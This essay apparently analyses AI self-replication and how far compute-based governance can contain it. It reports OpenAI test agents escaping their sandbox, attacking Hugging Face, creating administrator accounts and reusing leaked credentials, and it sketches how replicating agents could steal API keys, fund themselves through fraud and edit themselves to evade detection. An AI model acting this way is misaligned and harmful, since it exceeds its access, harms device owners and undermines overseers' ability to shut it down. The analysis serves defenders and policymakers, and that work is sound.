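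Palisade's results also support an early date. By May 2026, Qwen3.6-27B had completed the whole process in 33% of its runs, compared with 16% for Claude Opus 4.5, although the two used different harnesses and copied different models. A model within Anthropic's size limit could therefore break into a machine and set up a working copy of itself months before the forecast, at least on a target with a data-centre GPU.

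Models still fall short on these tests mostly because they are unreliable. GLM-5.2 succeeded on 39 of 40 devices across its five trials. To complete all eight devices in half of its trials without retrying any, a model would need to succeed on about 92% of devices. A model that succeeded on 33% would complete all eight about once in 7,000 trials. An agent that can notice a failure and try again would do much better, and coding agents have quickly improved at recovering from mistakes, among other skills.

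A small model could plausibly pass Anthropic's simplified test by the end of 2026 or within several months after. That would be a smaller step than the headlines about ovens and televisions suggest, because the model would still need to find real devices with weaknesses, get past their protections, and do its planning on the hardware it has captured. At 0.39 tokens a second, even a reliable 26B model would have trouble doing that before someone noticed. Home computers with gaming cards would run the model far faster and are more likely hosts than TV boxes, though they are more expensive and their owners are more likely to notice a slowdown.

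In 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that models might be able to "replicate and survive in the wild" at some point between 2025 and 2028, according to Futurism's *Anthropic CEO Says That by Next Year, AI Models Could Be Able*. That is a more demanding standard than replication alone. By May 2026 Palisade had shown replication under favourable conditions, but none of these experiments tested whether copies could survive on machines whose owners were trying to remove them.

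## Could copies running on scattered machines be shut down?

Whether anyone can shut down an AI agent depends mainly on where its model runs. A developer can stop a model on its own servers once it notices a problem. If agents on many machines send their requests to a provider's model, the provider can block those requests, but it has to identify them first. If the agents run their own copies of the model's weights, no single company can stop them all, and defenders have to remove copies faster than the agents make new ones.

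### Agents on the developer's own servers

In July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills in an isolated test environment, some of the agents got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to their test. METR's independent review found that about 700 agents took part in the attack and about 1,200 exchanged messages on an unapproved message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

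The models ran on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could act quickly once it understood what was happening. OpenAI says it found evidence on 20 July that its agents were involved. That day it stopped the test, blocked anyone from restarting it and cut the test machines' outgoing network access. It also disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts they had created. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of research models mainly responsible. On 29 July they found and shut down one last version that had seen little use, so finding every running version took nine days even inside one company.

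OpenAI had missed several chances to act sooner. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the hacking test, but the staff on call said there was no need to stop it. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator control of an internal software service. It took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and resumed hacking tests two days later. On 8 July agents reached the internet again.

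The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that Hugging Face itself cut off the agents' access on 13 July. OpenAI recognised its part a week later, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security-monitoring tool.

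Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model found login material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access. Whoever shuts down a group of agents also has to find the files and accounts they leave behind, or later agents can use them to continue the work.

OpenAI says the automatic review in its products would have flagged many of the agents' actions. The company was judging its own system after the event, but the claim is plausible because the tests ran without the usual safeguards. A central off switch worked in this case, and the weakness was how long people took to decide to use it.

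### Agents that call a provider's model

Many people run an agent on their own computer or a rented server while a provider runs the model. OpenClaw, a popular open-source harness, can work this way. Anyone can download the harness, and one OpenClaw agent differs from another only in a few text files, about 50 KB in all, which hold its instructions, personality and notes.

Such an agent could copy itself by renting a server, installing the harness and uploading the text files. The upload would take less than a hundredth of a second on a 60 Mbps connection, compared with half an hour for the weights of a 27B model at 4 bits. The new server wouldn't need a GPU. Current agents can do the technical steps, so this takes much less skill than copying a model's weights and getting them to run.

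The agent gets that ease by depending on other companies. If the provider closes its account, the agent cannot do anything until it finds another way to reach a model. It might do so by stealing people's credentials for commercial AI services, as TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* describes. The provider can cancel a stolen credential once the owner notices the bill, but by then the agent may have found others.

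Providers together process tens of trillions of tokens a day, and their main difficulty is telling these agents apart from paying customers. An agent that repeatedly opens accounts, sets up servers and works through the night without human input might look suspicious, but many legitimate automated services do the same. Providers will lose customers if they cut off accounts too readily, but waiting for proof will give the agent time to move.

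An agent can also edit its own files. If some edits help it avoid detection, the copies with those edits will last longest and produce most of the later copies. That could make the population harder to find over time, although edits that damage the copies could just as well end it.

For now, only a few companies offer the models best suited to long unattended tasks, so together they could shut down most agents doing those tasks. That control won't last, because open-weight models trail the frontier by roughly three to seven months. Once an open-weight model is good enough to sustain an agent, any hosting company can offer it. A shutdown would then require every host to cooperate, including careless ones.

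An agent could also rent a GPU and run an open-weight model itself. At $2 an hour for a data-centre chip, it would have to earn or steal $48 a day for each one. Possible sources of money include freelance work, donations, cryptocurrency schemes and fraud. In 2025, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best models consistently did well at tasks that involved obtaining computing power, but struggled to set up copies on it and to keep their access. Newer models are much better at setting up copies, so their difficulty keeping access matters more now. Renting leaves a payment record, and the company that owns the chip can switch it off.

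### Two million devices and forty chips

An agent that carries its own weights onto captured machines doesn't need a model provider or a company to rent it servers. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that such a replicator would be hard to shut down because it has "no centralized point to shut off". The worm built by Guan and colleagues is an early laboratory example. In *Import AI 467*, Clark calls it a "persistent, self-sufficient virus", but it ran on an isolated network where nobody was trying to remove it, so its persistence is untested.

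Anthropic estimated how much computing power such a population could gather by imagining one the size of Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices that an attacker controls). Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* puts Kimwolf at more than 1.8 million Android devices, while Tom's Hardware gives a peak of over 2 million.

If each copy of Gemma 4 26B ran on 15 devices, as in Anthropic's test with TV boxes, 2 million devices could run about 133,000 copies. At 0.39 tokens a second each, together they would generate 52,000 tokens a second. Anthropic equates this to roughly 40 H100 chips, or 1,300 tokens a second per chip, which is low for an H100. In the earlier batching example, one H100 produced about 2,200 tokens a second with a 27B model and 50 users. At that rate, 24 chips would match the botnet.

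Renting 40 H100s costs about $80 an hour. If the botnet could sell its computing power at the same price, each device would earn about a tenth of a cent a day. TV boxes would also earn very little by selling services on a freelancing site, which TechRadar mentions as a way a worm could cover its costs. Fraud might pay better, as it does for people who run ordinary botnets.

Even so, 52,000 tokens a second adds up to 4.5 billion a day. By METR's figures for GPT-5, that would be enough for as much software work as 560 to 5,600 people do in a full working day. A 26B model would fail at many of those tasks, and a copy would take days to finish each task it could do. The copies would be more useful for work that can be split into many small pieces, such as writing fraudulent messages, than for planning a difficult attack.

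The estimate also leaves out internet delays. The test boxes shared a local network, which Tom's Hardware notes increased the measured speed considerably. Hardly any home has 15 of these boxes, so a real botnet would have to split each copy across the internet. If each token passed once through all 15 boxes, with 30 milliseconds per hop, the speed would fall only from 0.39 to 0.33 tokens a second. If the boxes had to exchange results at every layer, it would fall much further.

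The estimate would be far too low for a botnet of better hardware. A gaming card with 24 GB of memory can hold all of Gemma 4 26B at 4 bits. Assuming 100 tokens a second, which is modest for such a card because the model uses only about 4B parameters per token, one card would match about 3,800 TV boxes, and 520 cards would match the whole botnet. We therefore can't estimate a botnet's computing power well from the number of devices unless we know what they are.

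### How quickly defenders would have to work

Suppose a population of copies doubles every d days when nobody interferes, and defenders remove a fraction r of the copies each day. Each day then multiplies the population by

2^(1/d) × (1 − r)

If the number of copies doubles every d days and defenders remove a fraction r of them each day, the population shrinks only if r is larger than 1 − 2^(−1/d). For a population that doubles every three days, defenders have to remove more than about 21% of the copies every day.

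Small differences in the removal rate compound quickly. A population of 1,000 copies that doubles every three days would grow to about 43,000 in a month if defenders removed 10% a day. If they removed 30% a day, about 23 copies would be left.

The table gives the break-even point for several doubling times. The last column shows the longest an average copy can survive without the population growing.

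| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Daily removal to break even | Average life of a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 days | Anthropic's longest set-up estimate for Gemma on TV boxes | 11% | 8.7 days |
| 3 days | Anthropic's shortest set-up estimate for Gemma on TV boxes | 21% | 4.3 days |
| 1.5 days | Average growth of the Toronto worm over a week | 37% | 2.2 days |
| 54 minutes | Average time per copy in Palisade's chain of GPU servers | Over 99.99% | 78 minutes |

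These doubling times rest on assumptions that favour the attacker. Anthropic's range of 71 to 150 hours, reported by Tom's Hardware, covers only the time to get a model running on new hardware. A real replicator would also have to find devices and break into them, and many attempts would fail. The time for Palisade's chain also excludes any search for targets.

Faster hardware would also give defenders less time. At 0.39 tokens a second, Anthropic's range works out to about 100,000 to 210,000 tokens to set up a copy. A gaming card that runs at 100 tokens a second could generate that many in 17 to 35 minutes. Defenders who have days to respond to an outbreak on TV boxes might have only an hour or two if it reached gaming computers.

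Copies would work in parallel, so their number could grow quickly even if each set-up were slow. A population that doubled every three days would go from one copy to 133,000 in 51 days. Tom's Hardware argues that the slow set-up makes a large botnet impractical, since infecting 2 million devices at 28 hours each, the fastest estimate for a smaller model, would take around 6,300 agent-years, but that work would be divided among all the copies. The stronger objection is that a large botnet would require millions of open devices and almost no removals for nearly two months.

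Removing a large population would also take a long time. If it had reached 133,000 copies and defenders then removed 30% a day, they would need about three months to get down to the last copy. They would have to keep up that rate even after so few copies remained that the outbreak no longer seemed urgent.

The removal rate would probably fall as well. Companies that watch their networks would clear their machines first, leaving more of the surviving copies on devices that nobody checks. If those copies could still reach enough neglected devices to double every three days, and defenders removed only 10% of them a day, the number of copies would start growing again, however high the average removal rate had been at the start.

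Securing devices slows the spread by leaving fewer machines for each copy to infect. If that stretched the doubling time from three days to six, defenders would need to remove 11% of copies a day, instead of 21%, to keep the total from growing. It also stops the same device from being infected again.

### What happened to earlier botnets

Defenders have broken up botnets before, though the effects have not always lasted. In 2021, law enforcement agencies from eight countries seized servers belonging to Emotet, a large malware network, and made arrests. Within a year, Emotet was spreading again. A population of independent agents would not have central servers like the ones police seized from Emotet.

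Mirai, which appeared in 2016, infected cameras, home routers and other devices that still had their factory passwords. Restarting a device removed the program, but the device could soon be reinfected if the owner had not changed the password. Mirai's creators published its code, and other people used it to build new botnets before an American court convicted the creators.

Both cases suggest that defenders can seriously damage a botnet without eliminating it permanently. The same would probably be true of an AI replicator based on an open-weight model, because even if defenders deleted every active copy, anyone with the weights and the harness could release it again. An agent might also adapt when owners fixed the weakness it relied on, whereas Mirai needed a person to rewrite it.

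In other respects, an AI replicator would be easier to deal with than an ordinary botnet. A botnet program is small and can sit unnoticed on a device until its operator needs it. A language model takes up much of a cheap device's memory and has to keep the processor busy for days to get anything done. An owner might notice that a TV box is slow or overheating, although many people would restart it or put up with it.

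### Would the copies be too visible to survive?

Cybersecurity experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* share O'Reilly's doubt that a large model could cross a monitored company network unnoticed. A 26B model split among 15 boxes would be harder to spot because each box would receive less than 1 GB, no more than it might download to play a film.

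The traffic between the devices is a better clue. The same 15 devices would have to exchange messages for every token for as long as the model ran, and internet providers could look for that pattern. A replicator could make itself less obvious by working more slowly, but it would then take longer to double, and defenders could control it with a lower removal rate. TechRadar reports that Anthropic also sees this trade-off between stealth and speed as an advantage for defenders.

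Infected devices might instead download the weights from a public website, as Tom's Hardware notes. This would avoid large transfers between infected machines, but it would also let defenders stop the downloads at a single source. The website could block the devices or withdraw the file, which would stop the downloads at least until the replicator found another source.

Defenders would also have far better models. Epoch AI estimates that the 72-chip rack described earlier can produce about 400,000 tokens a second with Kimi K2.6, a much more capable model than the one on the imagined Kimwolf fleet. That is nearly eight times the fleet's output. A security company could easily afford more computing power than the botnet had.

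More computing power would help defenders find infected devices, analyse the replicator and write fixes. But to change other people's machines, they would usually still need the owner's cooperation or a court order, and the makers of cheap devices may never issue an update. Internet providers can disconnect infected homes if they are willing to upset their customers. More computing power would therefore help least with neglected devices, where copies would survive longest.

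Experts disagree about how seriously to take Anthropic's warning. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in it, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, thought the possibility was reasonable to consider but said nobody yet knows how likely it is. Anthropic's researchers advise making it harder for replicators to spread, but also preparing for a world where "they are here to stay", as quoted by Cybernews.

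That advice is more modest than Dario Amodei's warning in September 2026 that, within a year or sooner, AI might be able to hijack "the entire internet" with "a persistent botnet". Anthropic's own estimate makes this hard to believe of a botnet made of TV boxes, since 2 million of them provide about as much computing power as five servers with eight H100s each. To gain much computing power, a replicator would have to capture data-centre machines, and The Korea Times reports that Anthropic's experiments did not demonstrate this.

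Data-centre machines are also much harder for a copy to keep, because their owners pay for the electricity, need the chips for other work and can switch them off. A copy might last for months on neglected home devices, but they are too slow for it to do much. Once small models can replicate reliably, it is therefore quite plausible that a small, slow population will survive because nobody manages to eliminate it. A large and powerful population that nobody can stop would need many fast machines whose owners fail to notice or act, as OpenAI failed to for several weeks.

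Smaller models would ease that constraint somewhat. If the memory needed for a given ability fell threefold in a year, five TV boxes could hold a model as capable as one that now needs fifteen, and the same botnet could run 400,000 copies. If each copy ran at the same speed, together they would still produce only about as much output as 120 H100s. Gaming computers would benefit more, because a single graphics card could run a model as capable as one that now needs three.

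## Which rules for containing AI depend on computing power being concentrated?

Removing copies from millions of home devices is slow because each device has a different owner. Most proposals for controlling AI would apply much earlier, while a model is still being trained on chips that belong to a few companies. Rules that count or track chips become less effective as a given ability needs less hardware, and some also fail when the hardware is spread out. Rules about publishing models and protecting weights depend less on where the chips are, but they are still somewhat affected.

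### Why regulators look at chips

Building a model takes data, algorithms and computing power. People can copy data and algorithms, but chips are physical objects. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) name four properties that make computing power easier to control. Large projects are detectable, because they need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Chips are excludable, meaning a seller can keep them from a particular buyer. Computing power is quantifiable, so a government can set a numerical limit and check whether it is met. The supply chain is also concentrated, with a few firms dominating several steps in making the chips.

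Scattering the chips affects some of these properties more than others. Detectability falls most, because a gaming card training a model looks much like one running games. Total computing power is also harder to measure when hundreds of people each own a small part of it. But the chips in a volunteer network come from the same few factories as those in a data centre, so distribution weakens controls on making or selling chips less than it weakens controls that rely on finding large buildings.

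Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments leave small-scale computing alone, to protect privacy and avoid needless burdens. They also say that governing AI through computing power has limits, because hardware and algorithms keep improving and some specialised models with dangerous abilities need little computing.

### Training thresholds

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

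Training INTELLECT-1 took 6 × 10^22 FLOP, about 170 times less computing than the EU's threshold, and training Covenant-72B took about 20 times less than the threshold. A network as fast as Folding@home at its peak would cross the threshold after 48 days and reach about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. So existing AI training networks can't reach the threshold, but a network as large as the one volunteers built for Folding@home, which served another purpose, could.

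The comparison overstates what the network could do. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that Folding@home's speed doesn't carry over directly, because training is a different kind of work. Scattered machines also need more computing to train an equally capable model. If 10,000 of them need six times as much, as the earlier extrapolation suggested, a scattered run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would produce a model that a data centre could train with about 3 × 10^24. The threshold would then cover the decentralized model but exclude stronger ones trained in data centres with less computing.

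It is harder to decide who would have to obey the law. The Act assigns the duties to the "provider", roughly whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. Every large decentralized run so far has had an obvious candidate. Pluralis supplied most of the computing for its network and checked each machine that joined, and Covenant-72B also had a company behind it. Kryś and colleagues note that most networks have either a central server that combines the updates or an organisation that assigns the work. When they wrote, no training network had removed both, though some developers want to.

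Without either, regulators would have to choose between several poor candidates for regulation. The software's developers may not know that a training run is taking place. The owners of the machines may each have contributed a thousandth of the computing. Whoever uploads the finished weights may be anonymous. Even a clear candidate can leave, as the founder of Covenant's company did. The most practical choice is probably whoever sells access to the finished model, because a business with customers can be found. Regulating sellers would still miss everyone who downloads the weights and runs them at home.

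Fixed thresholds also become less informative. If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today will take about 10^24 in two years, and its developer won't have to report it. Regulators could still use the threshold to identify the leading developers, because their training runs keep growing. A fixed threshold is therefore more useful for flagging new abilities than for tracking old ones as they spread.

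### Data centres and cloud customers

A government that doesn't trust developers to report their own training runs can monitor the sites where training happens. Sastry and colleagues discuss compulsory reports from developers and cloud companies, an international register of AI chips, and ways to check what kind of work a customer is doing without revealing its content. Some governments have started to collect such information. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that data centres in Malaysia will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use.

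A developer could try to avoid notice by renting chips from several cloud companies, training a copy of the model at each, and occasionally combining the copies over the internet. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring. Each cloud company would see only an ordinary customer. Regular transfers between the same addresses might reveal the training run, but the machines training INTELLECT-1 exchanged updates only about every 38 minutes, and a developer could disguise the pattern further.

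Kryś and colleagues suggest stricter checks on who rents chips, monitoring of workloads, information sharing between cloud companies, and controls built into the chips. They say work on the first two is moving too slowly. They also suggest that export rules pay more attention to memory speed and to the networking equipment inside servers, which affect how useful a chip is for large-scale training.

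Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz think the worry about decentralized training is overstated, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*. Only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model, even across several sites, so a government has few chip buyers to track. Cloud companies already record how much computing their customers use and how much data they transfer. A secret group of data centres would need large buildings, scarce chips and new fibre-optic cables, all of which are hard to hide.

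This is convincing for frontier models but less so for lower limits. At 40% of its stated speed, an H100 performs about 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest in 2025, would take almost 150,000 of these chips. A run at the EU threshold would take about 2,900, and renting them at $2 per chip per hour would cost $14 million. If a developer split the order between eight cloud companies, each would supply fewer than 400 chips. Splitting the run would waste about a third of the computing, by Epoch AI's figure for DiLoCo, so matching the result of a single site would cost about $21 million, which far more than a dozen companies could afford.

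Developers would have little reason to hide a model under a law like the EU's. The duties are mostly testing, security and paperwork, and a developer that wants to sell the model has to reveal it anyway. An outright ban would give people a much stronger motive to hide one.

The networks' progress so far supports Heim and Pilz. In 2025 Kryś and colleagues reported that Prime Intellect and similar companies had raised about $145 million and that the field was aiming for models as good as OpenAI's o3 by the end of that year. But Epoch AI notes that Prime Intellect trained its next, larger model, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting. Transformer adds that this could change because developers are relying more on reinforcement learning, which needs less communication between sites.

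### Export controls that follow the customer

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. These controls apply when the chips are sold, so they don't depend on the chips staying in one building. Their weakness was that a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a third country. American officials had advised that export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

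In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to close this gap. Its stated aim was to stop customers from getting around existing restrictions through data centres abroad (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that gives companies from China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). An H100 counts for 15,824 TPP, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

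The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones that share resources, balance work and replicate data as a unified whole. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule depends on who the final customer is, even when there are intermediaries. If a data centre won't provide information about its customers, the government presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use.

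Counting linked sites together would catch an operator that joined four of its own buildings by fibre, but it might miss a Chinese developer that rented 700 H100s from each of four unrelated companies and combined its copies of the model every half hour. Together the 2,800 chips could perform 10^25 FLOP in a little over 100 days. Each site would be below the limit, and it is doubtful that the four would count as a unified whole. Even if they did, each supplier would see only its own part, and the licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows.

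The rule's legal footing is also uncertain. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently on the premise that it needed new powers to regulate remote access. The House had passed that bill but the Senate had not when NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* appeared. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, a separate bill with provisions on remote access, the AI Overwatch Act, had a better chance of becoming law in early December 2026 because congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill.

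The same package includes the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to track the location or check the inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. This would help against smuggling, which gets easier as fewer chips are needed to be useful. But a tracker shows only where a chip is, and the owner of a chip in a permitted country can still rent it to anyone with an internet connection. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, also objects that the version a House committee passed in March allowed "periodic" inspections as one way to comply, and owners who know when inspectors are coming can move the chips first.

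American policy has meanwhile loosened elsewhere. In January 2026 BIS (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200, if they meet certain conditions. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP), a measure of arithmetic speed, below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. A limit on arithmetic speed alone would not capture how fast a chip can generate text, which also depends on memory bandwidth.

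### A treaty that caps training

The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. It would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Models that existed before the treaty could receive at most 10^23 FLOP of further training. Anyone who owned a cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

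The table shows how long different amounts of hardware would take to reach these limits and the EU's. It assumes the H100s run at 40% of their stated speed but uses Folding@home's peak speed without adjustment.

| Limit | FLOP | 16 H100s | 750 H100s | Folding@home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty: approval and monitoring | 10^22 | 18 days | 9 hours | 1 hour |
| Treaty: further training of older models | 10^23 | 6 months | 4 days | 11 hours |
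| Treaty: ban on new models | 10^24 | 5 years | 39 days | 5 days |
| EU: presumed systemic risk | 10^25 | 50 years | 13 months | 48 days |

An owner who stays within the cluster limit would therefore need five years to complete a banned run. Many owners could combine small clusters to finish sooner, so the draft counts chips as one cluster if they share a building, if the machines have more than 25 gigabits per second of bandwidth between them, or if their owners have networked them to work together. The bandwidth test does little to restrict decentralized training, which people have designed for links a hundred times slower. The last test would legally cover decentralized training, but inspectors would first have to discover that the machines were working together.

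INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B would all have needed approval under this treaty. Covenant's participants would have been fairly easy to find, because each needed eight B200 chips, enough to put a single machine over the cluster limit. Eight B200s have about as much computing power as 18 H100s, by Nvidia's specifications. Pluralis's volunteers, most of whom had gaming cards, would have been much harder to find.

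The treaty also requires governments to locate chips that companies have already bought. Scher and colleagues stress that the danger depends on the absolute number of chips that inspectors miss, rather than their share of the total. If inspectors missed 1% of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, someone who could gather or connect those 200,000 chips could perform about 7 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, more than the largest training runs of 2025 used.

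Falling hardware needs are the bigger long-term problem. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. To keep restricting the same abilities, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. At the tenfold rate that Epoch AI guessed, it would have to fall below two within a year. Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, but they doubt that anyone could monitor these computers and think it would be wrong to try.

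Their answer is to restrict research that makes training more efficient. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could rely on interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. They add that progress can come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer cut the computing needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery would come with little warning.

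Counting skilled people may not work for long. The proposed treaty dates from 2025, and by August 2026 Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research. If copies of a model can search for better training methods, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as what researchers do. Scher and colleagues mainly limit training, but they acknowledge that a model that could automate much of AI development, or cause a catastrophe when someone runs it, would call for more invasive controls on inference. They also say the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist.

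### A training rule cannot recall published weights

Limits on training don't stop people from running a model whose weights have already been published. Anyone with a copy of the weights needs only a machine that can run them. The treaty's cluster limit would not prevent this either, because sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory, enough for a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter or three copies of GLM-5.2 at 4 bits. People could run these models without being monitored.

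Governments could order websites to remove a model's file and punish people who share it. That would make the model harder to find and stop respectable companies from offering it. But a recall works only if everyone deletes their copy, and a model with 27 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, fits on a cheap memory stick. Anyone who keeps a copy can share it again years later.

Limits on further training don't help much with released models either. Researchers have fine-tuned capable models with as few as 1,000 examples. If each example is 10,000 tokens long, training a 27B model on them takes about 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP, or roughly an hour of one H100's arithmetic. That is about 1/6,000 of the level at which the treaty would start monitoring. Removing a model's safeguards could take similarly little computing, so the treaty's cap would prevent large improvements to old models but not this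 kind of change.

The United States briefly had a rule on exporting model weights themselves. In January 2025 it introduced a licence requirement for closed weights whose training took more than 10^26 operations, but not for published weights, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes. The government never enforced the wider framework, and a November 2026 rule removed the control on weights too, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes.

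Kryś and colleagues point out that even after a model's weights are published, running many copies takes specialised chips, usually in data centres, where governments can intervene. If distributed inference became practical without a central operator, governments would have fewer opportunities to intervene. For now such networks are slow, so control over data centres can still limit how many copies of a published model someone runs, though it can't prevent small-scale use.

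### Measures that need no map of the chips

A developer can keep a model's weights private and offer the model through its own servers. If the model turns out to be dangerous, the developer can withdraw it. This works even if no government knows where the world's chips are.

Keeping a model closed is more effective when few developers can build a similar one, since only one of them has to publish its weights. Open-weight models have recently trailed the frontier by about three to seven months, so one company's decision to keep a model closed delays the open release of similar abilities by about that long. Concentrated hardware therefore indirectly makes these decisions more effective, even though enforcing them doesn't require tracking chips.

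Securing unreleased weights helps prevent a theft from cutting short the same few months of delay. Good security cannot extend the delay once another developer trains an equally capable model, but it is useful whatever happens to hardware prices.

In 2025 Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, called the period before a new ability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". She argued that trying to stop abilities from spreading would eventually fail, and that societies should use this time to prepare. The idea resembles Heim and Pilz's "critical period". Kryś and colleagues cite Toner when they call for more research on making society resilient.

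How much time the buffer gives defenders depends on when they learn about an ability. If a company finds the ability in an internal model and tells the makers of vulnerable software two months before release, those makers get two more months to prepare than if the company had waited until release. Early testing and disclosure can therefore lengthen the buffer even when nothing slows the developers who are catching up.

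Governments have been taking longer to act than open-weight models have recently taken to catch up. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would replace the January framework, and its new rule on remote access came out 18 months later. According to Rehman, the March version of the Chip Security Act gave officials up to a year after passage to require security mechanisms on exported chips. A buffer of a few months is useful mainly for plans prepared in advance, such as a list of critical systems to check first and an agreement about who will get early access to a new model.

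Strengthening device security takes more time, but the protection lasts longer. Once a weakness is fixed, neither human criminals nor AI agents can exploit it, whichever model they use and wherever it runs. The home devices discussed in the last section would benefit most, but many of them will not get updates within any buffer, so it makes sense to start that work before a particular ability appears.

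### What tight containment costs

Whoever controls access to chips has power over who can build AI. Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power among the main risks of controlling computing power, along with threats to privacy and leaks of commercial secrets. The proposed treaty would put the United States and China in charge of an executive council, with inspectors in data centres and monitoring of individual researchers.

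Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers but think the present course is worse. They argue that between one and ten people might control an aligned superintelligence if someone built one. This argument is persuasive if superintelligence is expected soon, but it depends on the builders being able to control what they had made, which Scher and colleagues themselves think is unlikely. For anyone who expects slower progress, the treaty would certainly reduce freedom in order to prevent a concentration of power that may never happen.

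The objection about surveillance of ordinary computing is even harder to answer, because it gets stronger as hardware improves. Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale computing, and the treaty sets its cluster limit high enough to leave almost all individuals alone. Measured by memory, someone could own 40 RTX 5090 cards before reaching it. But a fixed exemption covers more capable systems every year. Lowering the limit would extend the rules to universities and small companies first, and eventually to people with gaming computers. A government would then have to choose between keeping a limit that no longer contains much and lowering it to a level most people would find intolerable.

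Restrictions would also hurt people who use open models for good purposes, such as researchers who study self-replication and the staff who defended Hugging Face. Kryś and colleagues add that distributed training could use private information, such as records from cars, without its owners having to give it to a central company. The resulting models might suit local needs better and give people an alternative to a few large providers.

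Kryś and colleagues recommend judging decentralized AI by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it would make possible beyond what people can already do. By that test, there is little case yet for restricting volunteer training networks. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with far more computing power than any finished decentralized run has used, and anyone can download the model. Shutting down every volunteer network would not remove that model or stop Moonshot from publishing the next one. The case for restrictions would strengthen if the large developers stopped releasing weights, because the networks might then be the main source of new open models.
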